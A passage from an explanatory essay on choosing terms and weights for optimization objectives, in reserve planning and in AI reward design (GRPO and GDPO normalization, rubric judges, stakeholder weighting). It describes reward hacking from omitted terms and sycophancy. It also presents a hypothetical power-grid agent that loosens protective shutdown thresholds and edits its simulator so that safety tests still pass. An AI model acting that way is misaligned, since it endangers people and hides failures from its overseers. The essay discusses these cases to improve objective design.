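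This seems to be direct evidence for checking the list of terms before the weights, though the test varied the weights only modestly. One scheme weighted species from 1 to 5 by extinction risk. Another used the consistency of the predictions, which hardly differed between species. Neither included a weight near zero or an error close to a hundredfold.

Average coverage can also stay the same when the map of selected areas changes. If new weights raise one species' coverage from 20% to 40% and lower another's from 40% to 20%, their average remains 30%.

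Another problem with the comparison is that the average appears to cover only the species in each run, so changing the species list changes the measure as well as the plan. In plans the size of Egypt's existing reserves, average coverage was 40% for butterflies alone and 22% for all three groups together. The same map could therefore score differently under two lists. Correcting for bias or switching models also changes the distributions used to calculate coverage, whereas a new weight changes only the plan. Measuring coverage this way probably exaggerates the importance of the data relative to the weights. El-Gabbas and colleagues themselves found "surprising congruence" in the priority sites across all their options.

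The two studies give a planner good reason to check the species list before arguing over whether a weight should be 2 or 3, but they don't justify ignoring a weight that could be wrong by a factor of 100.

### What an optimizer does with an omitted term

AI researchers also distinguish wrong weights from wrong terms. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarizes a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that makes this distinction. The best-known theoretical result on missing terms is in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but increasing any attribute uses up a shared resource.

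Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is a score of 5 on each, for a total of 20.

Suppose the designer gives well-being the wrong weight and the other three attributes a weight of 1. The middle column of the table shows the best total under the wrong weight if no score can fall below zero. The last column shows a harsher case, in which the system divides four units of effort among the attributes. Each attribute's score is the natural logarithm of the effort it receives, so scores can fall without limit.

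| Weight on well-being | True total, scores can't fall below 0 | True total, scores can fall without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 17.9 | −1.28 |
| 0 | 17.3 | no lower limit |

Halving the weight does little damage in either version. Omitting the term does more than four times as much damage as halving its weight in the first version, and unlimited damage in the second. With any positive weight, the optimizer eventually reaches a point where reducing well-being further would no longer raise its score, which never happens when the weight is zero.

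Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in general. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute a little further to increase one that the objective includes. Their main theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimizing any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push the person's true utility below any given level, provided that the attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds however the designer weights the remaining terms, so adjusting those weights can't make up for the missing term.

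The damage may take time to appear. In the recommender example, optimizing only revenue and engagement quality raised the true total at first, but it later fell below its starting value.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published alongside *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer argued that the requirement that more of every attribute be better was "doing a lot of work". Another noted that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the theorem's point informally.

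Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, and the second reviewer objected to both. The first remedy is to make the system hold constant every attribute left out of the objective. If one of those attributes is the height of a growing tree, the system would have to keep cutting the tree back. The second remedy is to have a person regularly update the objective so that it contains the attributes that matter most at the time. That requires knowing the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew it could use it as the objective instead.

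Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a trained system responds partly to its reward and partly to goals it has absorbed from its designers. If the reward accounts for 80% of its behaviour, an unmeasured quality keeps 20% of its true weight instead of dropping to zero, so the system may still put some effort into it. Overlap between qualities further reduces the neglect. For example, effort spent on accuracy may also improve coherence, even if nobody measures coherence.

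Designers can't always fix omissions by adding terms after something goes wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

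Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a safe objective must contain an impractical amount of information. Roughly, the designer has to specify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer has to specify about a million outcomes. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that this regularity would solve the problem. They also prove that an objective containing little information can still be useful if the optimizer stays close enough to a harmless starting policy, which a KL penalty with a large β encourages.

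### Whether more terms make an AI objective stable

Adding terms to an AI objective may not stabilize it, even though the 100-species plans were much steadier than the smaller ones. Kujala and colleagues added species by the dozen, and many of those species overlapped in range, so each addition tended to leave much of the existing map unchanged. An AI objective with three or four reward terms is smaller than even their smallest plans, and a new term may favor entirely different outcomes.

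OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the new reward contributed, but the case shows that testing additions separately can miss their combined effect.

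Extra terms also help less when they share the same errors. Suppose an objective averages n scores, each with a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average is

√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

If the terms' errors are independent, averaging 100 terms instead of 10 reduces the standard deviation of the average error from 0.32 to 0.10 times that of a single term. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only from 0.74 to 0.71. The Egyptian species data have a similar weakness. If surveyors mostly visit places near roads, adding more species from the same surveys makes the map more stable but not more accurate.

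Shared errors are a particular risk when developers score responses with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a single judge model checks one by one. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 responses that had been judged correct in training. Another model edited each response to remove whatever a criterion required, leaving only generic statements. Two judge models still gave credit for 82.0% and 69.8% of the criteria they had credited before. Adding criteria for the same judge would give a policy more chances to earn credit for empty text.

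Some criteria are also redundant. In one experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) labelled 11.3% of the criteria as duplicates and set their weights to zero. Otherwise, a criterion that appeared twice would have had double its intended weight.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training so that a policy can't rely on any single one. This may limit the harm from one flawed criterion, but it can't correct a flaw in the judge that affects every criterion.

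### Auditing the terms

Planners and developers can check their terms before they settle the weights:

1. List everything people want from the result before looking at what data exist. For each item that has no term, ask how far it could fall and whether lowering it would help the optimizer raise something else. If the answers are "a long way" and "yes", the omission is dangerous.
2. Look for terms that share a source of error, such as the same field survey or the same judge model. For a rubric, repeat the deletion test from *MetaRubric*.
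3. Unless the optimizer is exact, run it several times with nothing changed, to learn how much the results vary by chance.
4. Remove one term, keep the other weights as they are, and optimize again from the beginning. Compare the two results on every term, including the one removed. Do this for each term in turn.
5. Remove overlapping terms together. If two terms measure the same thing, removing either one may change almost nothing, while removing both changes a great deal.
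6. Halve and double each weight, and compare the effect with that of removing the term. If only removal matters, better data on the term are probably worth more than a debate about its weight. If halving the weight does as much damage as removal, the weight needs attention too.
7. Score the result on measures that are not in the objective, since a drop-one test can't reveal a term that was never there.

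Wang and Huang suggest a further check for AI systems, in which the developer estimates how much people value each quality, measures how strongly the reward model responds to it, and calculates a ratio that shows which qualities training is likely to favour. They claim that a ratio above 1 means too much effort will go into a quality, but this doesn't follow when effort is limited. If people value three qualities equally and the system acts on weights of 1.1, 10 and 0.5, the second gets most of the effort and the first gets too little. Comparing the ratios with one another is safer.

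The drop-one test takes much more compute for a large model than for a reserve plan. With ten terms and three training runs per setting, it takes 33 runs, including three with every term kept. A developer can screen the terms first by saving a large set of responses, rescoring them without each term in turn, and counting how often the highest-scoring response changes. Rescoring can't reveal new behaviour that a policy would learn without a term, so the developer still needs full training runs for the terms whose removal changes the highest-scoring response most often, and for any that guard against serious harm.

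## Putting the terms on a common scale

The *nominal weight* of a term is the number a planner or developer assigns to it. Its *effective weight* is how much the term influences the result, and the two can be very different.

Suppose a planner scores each reserve plan as species coverage in percentage points, minus cost in millions of dollars, minus boundary length in kilometres. Each term has a nominal weight of 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the variance in the total comes from each term, if the three vary independently.

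| Term | Standard deviation across plans | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Species coverage | 4 points | 0.4% |
| Cost | $0.5 million | 0.007% |
| Boundary length | 60 km | 99.6% |

The planner has in effect ranked the plans by boundary length. If the planner recorded cost in dollars instead of millions of dollars, the ranking would depend almost entirely on cost, and neither ranking would reflect anyone's view of what matters.

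The average level of a term makes no difference to a weighted sum. If every plan cost an extra $50 million, every total would fall by 50 and the ranking would stay the same. What counts is the weight multiplied by the spread. For uncorrelated terms with weights wₖ and standard deviations σₖ, term k's share of the variance is

wₖ²σₖ² / Σₗ wₗ²σₗ².

Terms reinforce one another when they rise and fall together, and partly cancel out when they move in opposite directions. Dividing each term by its spread removes the effect of units, but a term's effective weight also depends on the formula that combines them and on how many similar terms there are.

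### Subtracting costs or dividing by them

Planners usually combine a site's total biodiversity benefit B with its cost C in one of two ways, B − C or B/C. Kujala, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2018), in *Not all data are equal*, worked out how much influence this choice gives each data layer (a map of one species, one type of cost, and so on). They reviewed 39 studies that combined biodiversity data with data on costs, threats or habitat condition. The studies used an average of 741 biodiversity layers (median 97), and those that included costs used an average of 2.1 cost layers.

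If a site has a benefit (B) of 100 and a cost (C) of 10, a 10% rise in cost lowers B − C by 1.1%, from 90 to 89, and B/C by 9.1%, from 10 to 9.1. If the planner adds more species and the benefit doubles to 200, the same rise in cost lowers B − C by only 0.5% but still lowers B/C by 9.1%. The percentage drop in B/C is the same however many species the planner adds.

If a benefit is the sum of n_B similar layers, changing one of them by a fraction x changes the site's value by x/n_B. If the cost is the sum of n_C similar layers, changing one of them by x changes the benefit-to-cost ratio, B/C, by −x/(n_C + x). For the average number of layers in the reviewed studies, a 10% increase in one biodiversity layer raises a site's value by 0.01%, while a 10% increase in one cost layer lowers B/C by 5%. One cost layer can therefore affect site values as much as thousands of species layers combined.

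When sites are ranked by the ratio of benefit to cost, a weight on total cost doesn't change the ranking, because doubling the weight halves every site's value. A planner who thinks cost has too much influence has to change the formula. If the formula subtracts cost from benefit, the weight can change the ranking, but the planner must first convert benefits and costs to comparable scales.

### When costs change the ranking

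A large change in site values doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If every site costs 10% more, every B/C ratio falls by the same proportion. Whether a cost layer reorders the sites depends on how it correlates with biodiversity and how much it varies between sites. The table shows B/C for three sites in three cases, with the cost in brackets.

| Site | Benefit | Rich sites cost more | Rich sites cost less | Costs barely vary |
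|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 20 (2) | 5 (8) | 10.0 (4.0) |
| Y | 50 | 10 (5) | 10 (5) | 12.2 (4.1) |
| Z | 60 | 7.5 (8) | 30 (2) | 14.3 (4.2) |

Z ranks first and X last on benefit alone. Dividing by cost reverses this order when the richer sites are much more expensive, and preserves it when they are cheaper. In the last column, the richer sites cost slightly more, but not enough to change the order.

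Kujala and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ten species. They added one more layer and compared the new ranking with the old one, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. When the new layer was an eleventh species, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.98. When it was a cost, the correlation ranged from 0.92 when costs were low where biodiversity was high to −0.81 when costs were high there. Habitat condition, which multiplies the benefit instead of dividing it as cost does, showed the opposite pattern, changing the ranking most when the richest sites were in the worst condition.

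Summing over many species also reduces how much the benefit term of the ratio varies across sites, relative to its mean. If 100 species vary independently across sites, each with a standard deviation equal to half its mean, their sum has a standard deviation of 5% of its mean. A single cost layer with the same relative variation as one species has a standard deviation of 50% of its mean. Real species share habitats, so their sum varies more than this, but the cost layer often still has the larger relative variation.

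These formulas leave out targets and complementarity, so they are only a rough guide to what Marxan or Zonation would do. Still, they give planners reason to check cost maps at least as carefully as species maps. Kujala and colleagues suggest running the analysis with and without uncertain cost data to see how the costs affect the results.

### Grouping is also weighting

*Global synergies and trade-offs between multiple dimensions of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (Girardello, Santangeli and colleagues, 2019) used Zonation to rank the world's land by six biodiversity layers and three ecosystem-service layers. The biodiversity layers were the same three measures of diversity for mammals and for birds, and the services were stored carbon, groundwater recharge and crop pollination. Each biodiversity layer had a weight of 1 and each service a weight of 6, so that one service counted as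 much as all the biodiversity layers together.

The paper describes this as equal weighting, which is reasonable if biodiversity counts as one item and each service counts as another. But there are at least two other ways to weight the same nine layers equally.

| What is equal | Weight per biodiversity layer | Weight per service | Biodiversity's share | Services' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 1 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
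| The two groups | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Each service and all biodiversity (the study's choice) | 1 | 6 | 25% | 75% |

The carbon map covers carbon above and below ground. Splitting it into two maps, each with a weight of 6, would have doubled carbon's nominal weight, just as a duplicate criterion counts twice in a rubric.

The grouping matters for interpreting the results because it gave services three-quarters of the weight and biodiversity only a quarter. In the top 17% of land, the combined plan covered three times as much of the pollination benefit as a plan based on biodiversity alone, and only slightly less biodiversity. The weights make the gain in pollination less surprising and the small loss of biodiversity more impressive.

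Planners can avoid this kind of accidental weighting by assigning a weight to each group of layers, then dividing that weight among the layers in the group. Adding another bird map then redistributes the biodiversity weight without changing its total.

### How GRPO weights rewards by their spread

AI training has the same problem with spread, and here there is direct experimental evidence. A common reinforcement-learning method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds up the weighted rewards of each answer. If Rⱼ is the total for answer j, GRPO then calculates

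Aⱼ = [Rⱼ − mean(R)] / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a developer gives equal weights to correctness, scored 0 or 1, and style, scored by a judge model. In one group of four answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.05 for style.

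| Answer | Correctness | Style | Advantage if the sum is normalized | Advantage if each reward is normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 1 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Correct but plain | 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 0.75 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0.65 | −1.09 | −2 |

The variances are 0.25 for correctness and 0.0025 for style, so style accounts for about 1% of the total variance despite having half the nominal weight. GRPO's advantages therefore depend almost entirely on correctness.

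When all four answers to a prompt are correct, however, correctness doesn't vary, so all the variance comes from style. GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.05, which turns the same small differences in style into advantages of 1 and −1. The effective weights therefore vary from prompt to prompt and change as the model improves.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, this correlation is 0.995 for correctness and 0.10 for style.

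They also trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more during training. A version of Meta's Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it returned easy English instead of Japanese. When they normalized each reward separately, both scores rose slightly. A judge model preferred these translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's.

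Poor scaling and a flawed readability reward both contributed to the problem. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese. Normalizing each reward reduced this to 6%, but keeping GRPO and adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced it to 1%. Rescaling limits how strongly a model optimizes a flawed term, but fixing the term can work better.

### Normalizing each reward first

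In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a similar method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. For each reward k and answer j, GDPO calculates a separate advantage and then takes the weighted sum:

Aₖⱼ = [rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)] / std(rₖ), Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖAₖⱼ.

A final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

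The last column of the four-answer table shows the advantages before this final step. A correct but plain answer now gets the same advantage as a wrong but polished one. Few developers would want that, but it follows from giving the two rewards equal weights once they are on the same scale. With a weight of 0.1 on style, the four advantages become 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, almost the same as GRPO's. Normalization makes the weights easier to interpret, but the developer still has to choose them.

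Liu and colleagues also separated the rewards to preserve differences that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers, and the first answer fails both tests. GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the second answer passes one test or both. GDPO gives the second answer twice as large an advantage for passing both as for passing one.

In tests on using software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for correctness and brevity scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. With GDPO, 0.2% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 2.1% with GRPO. Before training, the model had scored 55.4% and 86% of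 its answers were too long, so training with either method made its answers shorter but less accurate.

Even on a common scale, weights may not work as intended, because some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly on AIME only at 0.25. Staying under a length limit is so much easier than solving a competition problem that the model learned to do it even at a weight of 0.5.

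The weights had a more visible effect in *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which used GDPO to train a model that turns music files into editable programs. With no weight on readability, the model wrote long note-by-note transcriptions. Raising that weight made the programs more readable but less faithful to the music, and the researchers settled on weights of 1 for faithfulness and 0.5 for readability.

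### When a small spread is mostly noise

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies whatever variation is left, including noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has nearly mastered one of two rewards. The remaining differences of 0.05 are random, but normalization turns them into advantages of 1.41 and −1.41.

Suppose that only one of four answers succeeds on the harder reward. It gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. If the noise happens to count against the successful answer and in favour of a failed one, their totals are 0.32 and 0.83, and training favours the failed answer.

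A small spread can also reflect a real difference between answers. Suppose 15 of 16 answers pass a safety check and one fails. The standard deviation is only 0.24, so GDPO gives the failed answer an advantage of −3.9. If the failure is real, the developer may want such a large penalty, but they can't tell from the spread alone whether it is a rare failure or a judge's random error.

Three methods published in 2026 try to solve the noise problem by changing the weights during training:

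- **DVAO**, by Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation in the group, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
- **SAW** makes each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean.
- **SA-MRPO**, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ. Here s is how far the average reward has risen from its minimum, at 0, to its maximum, at 1, and γ controls the strength of the adjustment.

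DVAO largely undoes GDPO's normalization, since multiplying a normalized reward by its standard deviation restores the original differences. In the four-answer example, style's share of the variance returns to 1%. Within each group, DVAO ranks the answers exactly as GRPO does and changes only the size of the update. The raw scales affect the result again, so the developer still has to choose them carefully.

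SAW removes the effect of units, but adding a constant to a reward still changes its weight. If scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.2. Adding 1 to every score lowers the ratio to 0.07, although no answer has become better or worse relative to the others. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters because rewards that can be negative need such a shift.

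SA-MRPO adjusts each reward's weight according to its average instead of its spread. With γ at 0.75, a reward that has reached 15/16 of its maximum keeps only an eighth of its nominal weight. That makes sense for a formatting rule, but for a safety check it would reduce the pressure to eliminate the last failures. Wang and colleagues also point out that the remaining improvement may not be achievable. If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a model can never honestly bring the correctness reward close to its maximum, so that reward will keep its extra weight.

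### Conflicting results

Each of the three papers reports that its own method did best overall, but their results for the other methods conflict. Jiang and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. DVAO reached average accuracies of 42% and 47%, against 39% and 46% for a plain sum of rewards. GDPO reached 13% and 15%, far below the models' accuracy before training.

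That collapse seems to have come from GDPO's final rescaling across the batch, or from how Jiang and colleagues implemented it, and probably not from normalizing each reward separately. A version they tested without the rescaling, but still with separate normalization, reached 39% and 45%. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that training sometimes failed without the rescaling.

SAW's gains were small. On tool use, adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one. SAW added less than 3% to training time. Dynamic weighting by Lu and colleagues added about 160% to 190%, because it calculates a separate gradient for each reward.

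Wang and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and brevity. The ranges show the standard deviation across training runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
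| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

Here GDPO did better than DVAO. SA-MRPO had the highest accuracy, but its lead over SAW is not much larger than the variation between runs. SA-MRPO and SAW both produced much longer answers than GDPO, so part of their advantage may come from putting less weight on brevity. In other tests SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of them.

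All these experiments used small models and two or three rewards. They support checking the scale of each reward, but they don't establish which automatic method is best.

### Checks to run before discussing weights

The planner should first write down each term's units, whether higher values are better, and how the formula combines the term with the others. If a term multiplies or divides the rest, changing its weight may not affect the result, so the planner should run the analysis with and without that term.

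The next step is to measure the spread of each term across realistic options. These could be a few dozen reserve plans that the agency could afford, or a language model's answers to a few hundred prompts, with several answers per prompt. The analyst then multiplies each spread by the term's nominal weight and calculates the correlation between each term and the total. A term with a correlation near zero has little influence, whatever its nominal weight.

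With GRPO or GDPO, the developer should measure each reward's spread across answers to the same prompt, because both methods compare answers only within that group. A reward that gives 1 to every answer on easy prompts and 0 to every answer on hard ones varies a lot overall, but it can't affect training.

If a term has a very small spread, scoring the same options again can help show whether the spread is noise. When a judge model gives the same answer scores that differ by 0.05, a spread of 0.05 between different answers is probably noise. If the repeated scores agree, the differences may be small but real.

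The next step is to choose a scale and keep it fixed. Many planners set the worst option to 0 and the best to 1, which makes the scale depend on the extremes. If one plan costs $2 million, another costs $4 million, and the rest fall in between, those two plans differ by a full point. Adding a $12 million plan that nobody would choose shrinks the difference to 0.2, which could change the winner. Agreeing on the endpoints in advance avoids this. Fixed scales can also work in AI training. Ichihara and colleagues calculated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations, and got results nearly as good as those from normalizing every group. But the right values differed between types of text, so a developer who fixes the scale needs to check it on the data the model will be used on.

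Similar terms should be grouped before anyone assigns weights. In AI training, the developer should also log the effective weights as training proceeds, since a reward that dominates at the start may barely vary by the end. Whoever sets the weights needs to see the range of every term, because a weight means little without it and people often overlook ranges when they state their priorities.

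## Setting the weights with stakeholders

A weight works as an exchange rate between two terms, such as tonnes of carbon per species. Few people have such a rate in mind when a planner asks for it. They work one out while answering, so the wording of the question can change the number they give.

### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is *direct rating*. Each person rates the importance of every term with a number, and the analyst divides each number by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

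In *swing weighting*, a person rates improvements in the terms instead of the terms' importance. They imagine a plan in which every term is at its worst level among the plans under discussion. They choose the term they would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, give that improvement 100 points, and rate the other improvements against it.

In *pairwise comparison*, people compare two terms at a time. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), they choose a phrase such as "strongly more important", which the method converts into a ratio between 1 and 9. In the trade-off procedure, they instead match amounts of the two terms, for example by stating how many extra species would be exactly as good as another 8,000 tonnes of stored carbon.

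Analysts can also ask people to choose between whole plans, or rank them, and then look for weights that would lead to the same choices. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) is a recent version in which experts compare the options from two opposite directions to reduce the influence of a single starting point.

In practice, these methods give the same person different weights, although in theory they should all agree. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) found this in experiments on five of the methods. One cause is the number each method starts from. A direct method called SMART gives 10 points to the least important term, and a person with four terms might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Swing weighting gives 100 points to the top term, and the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The top term then gets 50% of the weight with SMART and 29% with swing weighting, although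 the order of the terms is the same.

Verbal ratings cause a similar problem. "Strongly more important" means a ratio of 5 on AHP's usual scale and 2.33 on an alternative scale that Pöyhönen tested. People chose the phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22% and 18% of their answers respectively. If an objective has only two terms, choosing that phrase gives the more important term 83% of the weight on the usual scale and 70% on the alternative.

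In the trade-off procedure, the analyst has to choose a reference term to match the others against, even though there is no starting number. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weigh three features of an apartment. The weights they gave depended on whether the reference was the most or the least important feature, and using both references reduced the bias.

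Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers mostly to rank their priorities. If so, the ranking deserves more trust than the ratios between the numbers. Pöyhönen recommends combining methods and letting people see and revise the results with an analyst's help.

### A worked case

Suppose an agency is considering three plans for restoring a wetland. It cares about how many species meet their targets, how much carbon the wetland stores, and how much income farmers lose each year.

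| Plan | Species | Carbon (thousand tonnes) | Farm income lost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reedbed | 30 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Peat | 18 | 48 | 1.0 |
| Patchwork | 26 | 44 | 3.0 |

The analyst asks a member of the local council to imagine a plan with 18 species, 40,000 tonnes of carbon and a $3 million loss to farmers. The councillor would first raise the species count from 18 to 30, so that improvement gets 100 points. Cutting the farmers' loss from $3 million to $1 million seems 60% as valuable to the councillor, so it gets 60 points. Raising carbon from 40,000 to 48,000 tonnes gets 40 points.

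Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for species, 0.3 for income and 0.2 for carbon. The analyst then scores each plan from 0 to 1 on each term. Reedbed scores 1 on species, 0 on carbon and 0.6 on income, since its loss is three-fifths of the way from the worst to the best. Its weighted total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.68. Peat scores 0 on species and 1 on both carbon and income, for a total of 0.50. Patchwork's total is 0.43, so Reedbed ranks first.

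The points also imply an exchange rate between species and carbon that the councillor can check. A hundred points for 12 species is 8.3 points per species, and 40 points for 8,000 tonnes is 5 points per thousand tonnes, so one species is worth about 1,700 tonnes of carbon. If the councillor finds that absurd, the points need to change.

Suppose the analyst had asked only "how important is carbon?" The councillor, thinking of climate change, might have given carbon and species 100 points each and farm income 60. Peat would then win by 0.62 to 0.52. But those points would reflect the importance of climate change in general, not of the 8,000 tonnes by which the plans differ.

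Suppose a new survey then finds deeper peat, so the Peat plan would store 64,000 tonnes instead of 48,000. The swing in carbon triples to 24,000 tonnes. If every tonne matters equally, the councillor should now give that swing 120 points. Peat then scores 120 + 60 = 180 points and Reedbed scores 100 + 36 = 136, so Peat should win. The councillor's values haven't changed, but the right weight on carbon has risen from 0.2 to 0.43. The councillor therefore can't usefully answer "How important is carbon?" without knowing how much carbon is at stake.

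### People adjust too little for the range

Experiments suggest that the councillor would probably not raise carbon to 120 points. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) measured how much people changed their weights when the range of outcomes changed. People adjusted less than the theory requires, both when they stated ratios directly and when a regression estimated their weights from their judgements, although the bias was smaller with the regression.

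*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), a review, reports the size of the error using von Nitzsch and Weber's index of range sensitivity, which is 0 if people ignore a change in range and 1 if they adjust their weights fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber found values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean in a 2005 study.

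If the councillor adjusted only a third of the way, they would raise carbon from 40 points to 67 instead of 120. Peat would then score 127 against Reedbed's 136, and the agency would choose Reedbed, the wrong plan by the councillor's own standards.

The method of eliciting weights makes a large difference to how much people account for ranges. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat's review, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges when the task makes them compare a change in one term with a change in another.

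When people weight an objective, they may also have their own range of values in mind. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, weights didn't respond at all to the range of the options. They responded substantially in the sixth, which used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. This suggests that someone who rates "price" is thinking of prices in general, not of the three being compared. But an analyst can't simply rely on that private range, because Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

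Monat concludes that planners should stop asking people to adjust their weights and instead fix a wide scale, from what each person considers terrible to excellent, then ask for ordinary importance ratings. In the main experiment, 42 students and staff at an American university compared three cars priced within 1% of one another. One car cost $100 less than another but got one mile per gallon less and scored a point lower for style. Six people's swing weights favoured the cheaper car, but nobody's importance ratings on the wide scale did.

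Monat counts those six as errors, though it isn't irrational to prefer $100 to a point of style. The wide scales also varied between people, with the "terrible" price ranging from $22,000 to $60,000 and the "excellent" price from $10,000 to $22,000. If two people both give price a weight of 0.5, but one has a scale $10,000 wide and the other has one $40,000 wide, saving $100 counts four times as much for the first person. People using wide scales therefore still have to match their weights to a range, although that range is fixed.

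Swing weighting doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another of Monat's examples, price has a weight of 0.7 before any adjustment, and three cars differ in price by only $200. With an index of 0.62, the figure Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still beats a much better one by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat chose the numbers to produce this result, and acknowledges that under-adjustment often leaves the final choice unchanged. The risk is greatest when the options hardly differ on a term that people care about strongly.

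### Splitting a term raises its weight

People also tend to give an objective more total weight when it is divided into more detailed parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found this by having people weight the same objectives at different levels of detail.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer one explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They propose that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust towards their real priorities, but not far enough. Suppose the councillor, whose real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, adjusts only halfway. The table shows what happens when the analyst splits carbon into soil carbon and plant carbon.

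| | Real weight | Stated, carbon as one term | Stated, carbon as two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.375 |
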